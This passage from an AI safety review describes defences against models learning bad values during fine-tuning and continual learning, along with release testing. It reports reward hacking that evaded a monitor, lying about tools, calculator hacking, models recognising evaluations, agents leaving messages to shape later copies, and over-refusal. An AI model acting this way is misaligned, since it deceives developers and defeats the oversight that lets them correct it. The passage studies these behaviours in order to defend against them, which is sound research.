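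Developers can't expect to find every trigger by guessing at wordings, but the model's activations can help. Kwon and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and measured how similar they were to the average for the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-weight model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt brought misalignment back, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. For writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. Developers could use activation similarity to decide which prompts to test first, although it hasn't been shown to cause the relapse.

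A fixed training instruction can also weaken the behaviour the developer wants. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a model can tie everything it learns to the instruction, and then show less of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour without it. Some of inoculation's apparent success therefore comes from the difference between training and test prompts. Rewording the instruction between examples reduced the effect. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, also attribute both the triggers and the lost skill to using the same instruction for every example.

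Training the model on its own answers also helps. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers and then tested under the exact training instruction. It gave misaligned replies to 21.6 per cent of questions when another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried using a made-up token in the instruction, but every similar cue still raised misalignment.

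A more direct repair puts the inoculation instruction back in the prompt and trains the inoculated model to answer as it would without the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests this method on three models. Gautam and Shah report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that it reduces misalignment under the original instruction and related prompts, using few resources.

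### Putting the bad lesson in weights that can be deleted

A developer can avoid relying on a prompt by training the bad lesson into separate weights. These are usually an adapter, the small set of weights that methods like LoRA add to a model and train.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train two adapters. They train the first on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train the second on the mixed data. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The developer then discards the first adapter and releases the model with the second.

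An adapter can produce behaviour that an instruction can't. A model trained to refuse hate speech won't write it when prompted to, so an inoculation prompt gives little protection against learning it. Inoculation adapters did suppress hate speech, and they left far fewer triggers than inoculation prompts did. In three experiments where the prompts had created triggers, the researchers found none with the simplest kind of adapter, even after an automated search for new ones.

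Averaged over nine experiments, the simplest adapter suppressed the bad trait strongly but kept less of the good one than inoculation prompting did. A version that could turn both adapters up and down during training kept more of the good trait, but left more of the bad trait and some triggers. These averages are very uncertain, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

### Choosing which weights learn from which example

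Unlike an inoculation adapter, which needs a separate collection of bad examples, gradient routing works directly on the mixed data. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud and colleagues, multiplies each example's gradients by a mask, a list of numbers (usually 1s and 0s) that sets how much each part of the network can learn from that example. If an example's gradient is (2, 5) and the mask is (0, 1), only the second weight changes.

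In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted material. In one model, the reserved part was 1 of 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 2,048 units that process each word. How the method handles an example depends on the example's label.

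| Label | Weights used to read the example | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Wanted | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to work without its reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method has to work even when some of the bad data is unlabelled, because a developer never catches all of it. The researchers trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted material, and left some of it unlabelled. In one run, the model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens. The leakage into the ordinary weights was therefore equivalent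 to only about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish. If they had filtered the data instead, the model would have learned from all the Spanish that the filter missed.

This is probably because the labelled examples train the model to handle Spanish in the reserved weights. An unlabelled Spanish story then uses those weights too, and training on it changes them most. In the tests, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest was tiny by current standards.

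In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the reserved weights to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that had been trained on Wikipedia. The model had learned everything else slightly less well, as if it had trained with 5 or 6 per cent less computing power, but the biology was hard to restore. Bringing it back took 350 steps of further training on biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data needed. It took 50 steps when the biology had been removed with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

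### Routing reward hacks

Both of those experiments removed knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a disposition, the habit of reward hacking. The researchers added two adapters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor checked answers for cheating. Only the adapter to be deleted learned from the answers it flagged, and both adapters learned from the rest.

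The task was to write a short program that combined given numbers into a target number, and to write the test that checked the program. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by dropping the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

When the researchers used the monitor to lower the reward, the model stopped writing empty tests and instead learned to drop the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With routing, the reward stayed the same whether or not the monitor detected the cheating, so the model gained nothing by hiding it. It kept writing empty tests in up to 38 per cent of answers during training. After the researchers deleted the second adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the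 model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

The undetected kinds of cheating may have stayed rare because the model could still get reward from the detected kind. If so, the result depends on the monitor detecting whichever trick the model finds first. But in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, routing helped even where the model used undetected tricks throughout training.

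Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which lowering the reward was known to backfire, so the experiment doesn't show how often routing would be the better choice. Routing often taught the main skill less well. The model may cheat so often during training that it has few honest answers to learn from, and some of what it learns from them ends up in the adapter that the developer deletes. The researchers reduced this loss by also training the remaining adapter alone. Without that step, the skill fell to almost nothing in two of the six simple tasks.

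They also tried routing with imitation, which is closer to training on records of agents' work. Half of the records showed cheating on coding tasks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When the researchers told the finished models to cheat, the model trained with routing did not cheat on any of the 99 test tasks, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated on about 30 per cent. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, and deleting an adapter that had learned from all the data gave a model that solved more tasks than the one trained with routing. The benefit for ordinary use is therefore unclear, especially with only one training run for each method.

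### Blocking a direction

Projection needs no extra weights. The developer estimates a direction in which movement would harm the model's values and removes that part of each update. If the update is u and the protected direction is d, the new update is

u − (u·d / d·d) d

In a model with just two weights, an update of (3, 4) moves 4 units along a protected direction of (0, 1), and removing that movement leaves (3, 0). If skill improves along (1, 0), the update adds 3 points of skill both before and after this projection. But if skill improves along (0.6, 0.8), the gain falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 points to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

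Alssum and colleagues tested a version called A-GEM, which stores some safety examples and calculates their gradient during training. It changes an update only if the update would make the model worse on those examples. After harmless maths training, the attack success rate was 0.9 per cent with A-GEM and 66.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. When 10 per cent of the training examples were harmful, the rate with A-GEM was 16.6 per cent. A-GEM guarantees only that a small step won't make the model worse on the stored examples, and harmful training examples push directly against what those examples teach.

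### Repeating old lessons

The alternative is rehearsal, which mixes the stored safety examples into the new training. The version that worked best for Alssum and colleagues also stores the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the new model for moving away from them. They compared it with methods that need no stored examples, including one that keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to those of the safe model, and SafeLoRA, which applies a projection to the adapter after training. The table gives results for a Llama 2 model trained on maths problems with 10 per cent harmful examples.

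| Method | Attack success rate | Maths problems solved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Rehearsal with stored scores | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Activations kept close | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Projection during training (A-GEM) | 16.6% | 20.6% | not reported |
| Projection after training (SafeLoRA) | 24.4% | 23.0% | not reported |

Rehearsal prevented nearly all the damage and lowered the maths score by less than two points, but it made the model refuse one harmless request in seven, possibly because the stored examples were all refusals. Even with 50 stored examples instead of 250, the attack success rate was only 3.5 per cent.

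The table's even better results for keeping the activations close are doubtful. Across the study's three tasks, five of the six figures for this method are identical with and without harmful data, which suggests a copying error. When 20 per cent of the examples were harmful, attacks succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time with this method and 3.5 per cent of the time with rehearsal. A developer who can't be sure how contaminated the data is should prefer rehearsal.

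### What the defences stop a model from learning

A defence can look good simply because it prevents all learning. Kaczér and colleagues checked for this by training models on new skills as well as on data that causes emergent misalignment. One of their defences penalises the model when its token probabilities differ from the original model's, which keeps it close to the original in general.

Another, preventative steering, is the counterpart of an inoculation prompt inside the network. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it along with the persona vectors used for screening data. During training, the program adds a vector for the bad trait to the model's activations,

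h′ = h + αv

where h is the activations at one layer, v is the persona vector and α is the strength. The vector supplies the trait, so the weights have less need to learn it, and the developer removes the vector after training.

The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions about the subject of the training data, averaged over the four datasets. The last two columns give scores on arithmetic with redefined symbols, which the model learned by imitation, and on maths problems, which a smaller model learned by reinforcement.

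| Defence | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, same subject | New arithmetic | Maths by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| Staying close to the original | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| 5% ordinary good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
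| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | not tested |

Keeping the model close to the original prevented most of the misalignment, but it also made the new arithmetic impossible to learn, because the original model would never have given the right answers. It did not have this effect on questions in Faroese, a language the model could hardly use, so how much it hinders learning depends on the task.

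Steering worked well with imitation learning but very badly with reinforcement learning, where the maths score fell far below the 66.3 per cent the model had achieved before training. A model steered towards a bad character probably writes worse answers, so it has less to learn from. Weaker steering left the score at 66.0 per cent, so the model learned nothing.

Adding good examples worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which models they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. They left out refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent.

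They counted it as a success when a model still learned the bad behaviour on its own subject, because they had in mind a company that lets customers train models for special purposes. For a developer who learns from users, it is a failure. A model that gives dangerous advice to a third of the people who ask for medical advice is unacceptable even if it behaves well on every other subject. By that standard, only steering and keeping the model close to the original helped much, and neither solved the problem. Adding good examples also left hidden triggers in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, so its low score on general questions may overstate how well it works.

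### Naming the lesson and finding its place

Most of these methods assume that the developer can say beforehand what the model must not learn. The assumption is partly right. When Tan and colleagues replaced an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code with a similar one that didn't, the protection disappeared. But a broad description was often enough. Training on strange tastes in art and music made GPT-4.1 misaligned, and the malicious-assistant instruction reduced the effect even though no one would think to call such answers malicious. In another test, where the data contained a secret trigger, an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" protected the model without naming the trigger.

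In those cases, the researchers already knew that something was wrong. A developer with a million conversations may not know whether to worry about flattery, careless code or something nobody has thought of, and each problem needs its own instruction, adapter or direction. Inoculating clean data did little harm in Wichers and colleagues' tests, apart from one dataset on which the model became worse at following instructions, so a developer could tolerate some wrong guesses.

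The methods that use separate weights or directions also assume that the model can store the lesson apart from the skill. Shilov and colleagues measured how much different texts changed each part of their network. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, as they had hoped, but the ordinary weights changed by similar amounts for both languages. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation in their early experiments on reward hacking.

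Spanish and biology are also unusually easy to separate, because each has its own vocabulary. Flattery uses the same words as honest praise, and whether a compliment is flattery depends on the work it describes. A developer could delete that judgement and keep the network's knowledge of the work only if the network represented the two separately.

Control experiments with inoculation adapters partly support separation. An adapter of random numbers gave no protection, so the adapter has to encode the trait. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait still reduced both the good and the bad behaviour somewhat. As with a fixed prompt, the model had probably made part of what it learned depend on the adapter being present.

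### Training good values directly

A developer who can't name the bad lesson can try to strengthen the good values. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

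Direct training can be combined with the other methods. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, two of the three models had learned from examples of good AI behaviour in their first phase of training. Inoculation reduced misalignment in these two by as much as in the third, to within 3 percentage points. But without inoculation, all three had about the same rate of misalignment after the harmful fine-tuning, between 6.6 and 7.3 per cent, so the earlier training alone had given little protection.

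In the Anthropic interpretability team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Like inoculated bad values, good values may therefore appear only when a prompt resembles the training data.

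## Deciding whether to release an update

None of these methods reliably prevents a model from learning bad values, and some leave behaviour that appears only under certain prompts. The developer therefore has to test the updated model itself, as well as filtering or weighting its training data, before deciding whether to release it.

### What to measure

An update needs separate scores for skill and values, because in a combined score a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. The value tests should use prompts and graders that weren't used in training. OpenAI's vote-based A/B test of GPT-4o didn't meet that standard.

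The results should show harmless and adversarial conversations separately, because a combined figure can hide a large fall in safety in the adversarial ones. In the small BlenderBot model, safe replies fell by 0.4 points in harmless conversations and by 4.4 points in the most adversarial ones. A test with 95 per cent harmless conversations and 5 per cent adversarial ones would have shown an overall fall of 0.6 points. The test also needs harmless requests on sensitive subjects, to measure over-refusal.

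The developer can check whether the update caused a change by giving the same tests to an otherwise identical agent without the update, like the paired agents in SEABENCH. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends repeating the same tests over time on matched agents with and without the learned material, and logging what the agent stored between tests. The two agents can differ by as little as one memory entry. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), researchers froze an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, removed one entry from a copy, and compared the two versions five times on later tasks.

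A gate can also be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which studies agents such as robots, warns that a gate that rejects every update has a perfect safety record but keeps the agent from learning anything. It proposes counting the useful updates a gate rejects as well as the harmful ones it accepts.

### How many prompts a test needs

Even a well-designed test can miss a real loss of safety if it is too small. If each model answers its own random set of prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

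n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of safe replies before and after the update. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, counting alarms in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, known as 80 per cent power. For BlenderBot's fall from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent, n is about 1,900. Smaller falls need far more prompts:

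| Fall from 64.2% safe | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 6.7 points | 830 |
| 4.4 points | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 36,000 |
| 0.2 points | 900,000 |

With 500 prompts per model, a test would miss the 4.4-point fall about 70 per cent of the time. The prompts also have to be independent, because 20 rewordings of each of 95 requests provide less information than 1,900 different requests.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are difficult for any model, and with separate sets one model may get more of them by chance. With shared prompts, only the cases where the models differ count towards the change. Suppose only the old model is safe on 8.2 per cent of prompts, and only the new model is safe on 3.8 per cent. The fall is still 4.4 points, but about 480 prompts are now enough. The reduction depends on how often the models agree. If their answers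 were unrelated, they would differ on about 47 per cent of prompts, and the developer would again need about 1,900.

A test that finds no significant fall in score doesn't show that the update is safe. If two models each answer a separate set of 500 prompts and both score 64.2 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference still runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 6. A more careful developer would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2 points, and release the update only if the interval excludes anything worse. But with 500 prompts per model, a harmless update would pass this rule only about one time in ten, and a looser rule would let through more harmful updates. For a harmless update to pass the 2-point rule 80 per cent of the time, the developer would need about 9,000 prompts per model.

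### Small losses that add up

Frequent updates make this harder, because each one may change the model too little to measure. For example, a hypothetical model that updates every five hours, as Cursor's does, might lose 0.2 points of safety each time. After a week and about 34 updates, it would have lost 6.7 points. Confirming the loss from any single update would take about 900,000 prompts per model, and a rule that accepted any update within 1 point of the previous version would accept them all. But if the developer had kept the original model for comparison, 830 prompts per model would probably be enough to detect the whole week's loss.

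Each new checkpoint should therefore be compared with a fixed reference as well as its predecessor. *Thomson* (2026), an account of continued training on an already capable model, similarly says that tests must establish what has changed since the starting checkpoint. The predecessor is still needed to identify which update caused a loss, and it can reveal a loss that comparison with the reference would miss. If earlier updates had raised safety by 3 points, an update that lowered it by 3 would look harmless compared with the reference. Keeping the reference model itself, and not just its scores, lets the developer run new prompts on it as users and attackers change their methods.

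Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 34 updates a week and 20 value tests for each, a 5 per cent error rate would give about 34 false alarms a week even if nothing changed. A developer who reacts by rerunning failed tests until they pass will release some bad updates that passed by chance.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how ordinary use could slowly make a model less safe. Users of a coding assistant sometimes push back when it refuses, many for a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may refuse a little less often after each round, without anyone attacking it. The scenario is hypothetical, but self-distillation from users' replies carries the same risk. The essay suggests limiting how far a model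 may move from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it when it reaches that limit.

Agents with personal memories are harder still to test, because each user's copy learns different things. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that testing after every change would be ideal but isn't feasible for such systems. They propose running agents through long simulated histories before release, then using the results to predict how deployed copies will develop. They acknowledge that this may be difficult because, as in other dynamical systems, small early differences can grow large.

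### Replaying real conversations

Developers who learn from their users already have the data for a more realistic test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations through a candidate model. The program picks a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps the conversation up to that point, and has the candidate write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour and looks for new kinds. After the release, the same graders check real traffic, so the developer can see how accurate the forecasts from the replayed conversations were.

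The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the team filed its forecasts before the release, then revised them after improving the simulation but before looking at the results. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
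| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave clear warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold. In this form of reward hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation also missed a rise in how often the model encouraged emotional reliance, which would matter to a developer who trains on users' approval.

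In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast across all the releases studied was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered harmful content, and in 13 cases its actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual test in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses involved extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

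For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. This no-change forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the researchers could identify those cases only after the release, and the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on them. The method is therefore useful for release decisions mainly because it can warn of large changes, though it missed some of those.

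Most of the largest errors came from the simulation itself. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, some rates differed from those in real use. The team suspects the cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, and has since fixed that difference. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That error comes from changes in what people ask, which a developer can't fully know before the release.

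The method also needs many conversations. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 replies takes about 235,000 replies per model, if the two models answer different prompts. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so developers still need to attack the model deliberately and run tests aimed at rare, severe harm.

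For an update trained on user data, the replayed conversations must be ones the model didn't train on. The method also replays only one reply at a time. Because the users were reacting to the old model, the replay can't show how they would respond to the new one over several turns. Simulating multiple turns brought no meaningful improvement in OpenAI's early experiments, though it may help with flattery and dependence because they can build up during a conversation.

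Testing agents raises a further problem, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. The researchers had another model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls, with access to a copy of the code and records of earlier calls. When a model was given a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it picked the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

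### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations also makes it less likely that a model will recognise a test. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For standard tests of coding, mathematics, reward hacking and scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), the rate was 99 to 100 per cent. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

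GPT-5.2 could recognise tests when asked, and it sometimes also thought about being tested without being prompted. Its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8 per cent of the scheming tests, 1.2 per cent of the reward-hacking tests and 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Another model read the reasoning and judged that such thoughts influenced decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. The study didn't measure how much safer the model behaved because it recognised a test, but a good score on a recognisable test is still weaker evidence of how a model will treat its users.

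Continual learning could make safety tests less reliable. The Oxford Martin essay warns that if test conversations enter the learning data, the model may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. Developers can at least mark those conversations and leave them out of training.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Release tests are most informative when the model stops changing after it passes them. Developers have so far been able to train a model for safety after it learned most of its skills, test it, and then freeze it. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that learning in deployment ends this "last-mover advantage", because the model keeps learning after the developer's safety training and tests. In their essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they add that agents could also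 learn dangerous information that the developer had removed from their original training data. Samuel Knoche had already warned in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that much alignment research assumes frozen weights.

Subramani and colleagues describe three ways a deployed agent's goals might change. In one, the developer loses control over what the model learns from its tasks. In ordinary training, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent at work learns from whatever its job rewards. People paid by the billable hour may become less honest about their time, and an agent rewarded the same way might too.

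An agent's values can also change through reflection. An agent that has to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and may resolve them by adopting a simpler, broader principle. Some people have moved this way from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that only overall welfare matters. If the agent stores the new principle, it will carry it into later tasks. The principle could be an improvement, or it could justify actions that the original values ruled out.

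Values might also spread between copies of a model through shared memories or weight updates. An agent that wants to influence later copies has a reason to leave them messages, so its values may spread more easily than those of other agents. The three routes could reinforce one another. For example, a bad habit from one job could become a general goal through reflection and then spread to other copies.

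The evidence for the first route is much stronger than for the other two. In several experiments, training on narrow tasks or learning from harmless work made models less safe. For reflection, the argument so far rests mainly on analogies with human philosophers. For spread between copies, the essay's main example is chatbot personas that persuaded people to post text that would bring out the same personas in other chats. A shared memory would remove the need for a human go-between, but this doesn't show how far harmful values would spread.

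### Value training can continue too

The simplest reply to the last-mover argument is that safety training can come last again in every cycle. A developer who retrains in batches can end each batch with value training and tests, even if the batches run every day or every few hours. The argument then applies only to what the model learns between tests. Subramani and colleagues themselves suggest a small amount of daily training on the model's intended character before each new version goes out. They also note that continual learning could speed up corrections, since a developer who sees an agent fail in a new situation could quickly retrain it to do better.

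*Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes continual alignment as training for current preferences while keeping the model close to earlier versions that behaved well. Leaving out an optional term for stored preferences, the loss is

L = L_new + λR

where L_new is the loss on current preferences, R measures how far the model has moved from the earlier versions, and λ sets how much that movement counts. If R compares the model only with its immediate predecessor, small changes can still add up, so training needs a fixed reference for the same reason that testing does. If λ is too large, the model may be unable to learn new skills, as happened when Kaczér and colleagues kept a model close to the original.

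Repeated value training also has weaknesses. According to the abstract of the 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change. Subramani and colleagues say it is unclear whether methods that let an agent keep learning skills would work as well for values. Value training may also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they trained on insecure code and then on good chats.

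Another response is to limit what an agent can learn on its own. Subramani and colleagues consider the risks much smaller when updates are readable and can't move the agent far from the version that was tested. An agent could also avoid learning from any output that a monitor rejects. They think it somewhat unlikely that companies will give the public agents whose weights can change without limit, though competition from open models could push companies to do so.

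### Going back to an earlier version

If a developer releases a bad update, they can restore an earlier checkpoint. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends keeping the old checkpoint for this purpose whenever retraining changes all of a model's weights. Restoring a checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, including useful skills.

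The developer also has to know which checkpoint to restore. With updates every five hours, a problem that takes three days to discover may have started 14 versions back. If the damage built up slowly, no single version marks its start, and the developer has to weigh the skill lost by restoring an older version against the safety gained. Saved test results for every version make that choice easier.

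After withdrawing an update, a developer may need to restore more than the model's weights. An agent may have written bad notes or faulty tools while running the withdrawn version, and the old model will keep using them unless the developer rolls those back too. If the withdrawn model flattered people and they voted for its replies, those votes are still in the data and could teach the next version to flatter. Recording which version produced each conversation lets the developer find these votes and leave them out.

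Rolling back an update can't reverse all of its effects. It can't recall an e-mail that revealed someone's bank balance or undo a decision someone made on bad advice. It also doesn't change other models that have trained on the withdrawn model's answers, or copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

Releasing an update to a few users first limits irreversible harm. Suppose an update causes such harm once in 100,000 conversations, and the service handles 10 million a day. A full release would cause about 100 such harms on the first day, while a release to 1 per cent of users would cause about one. But a single case may go unnoticed or look like an accident, so the developer has to run a small release for longer to learn much from it, and can't do that if they replace the model every five hours.
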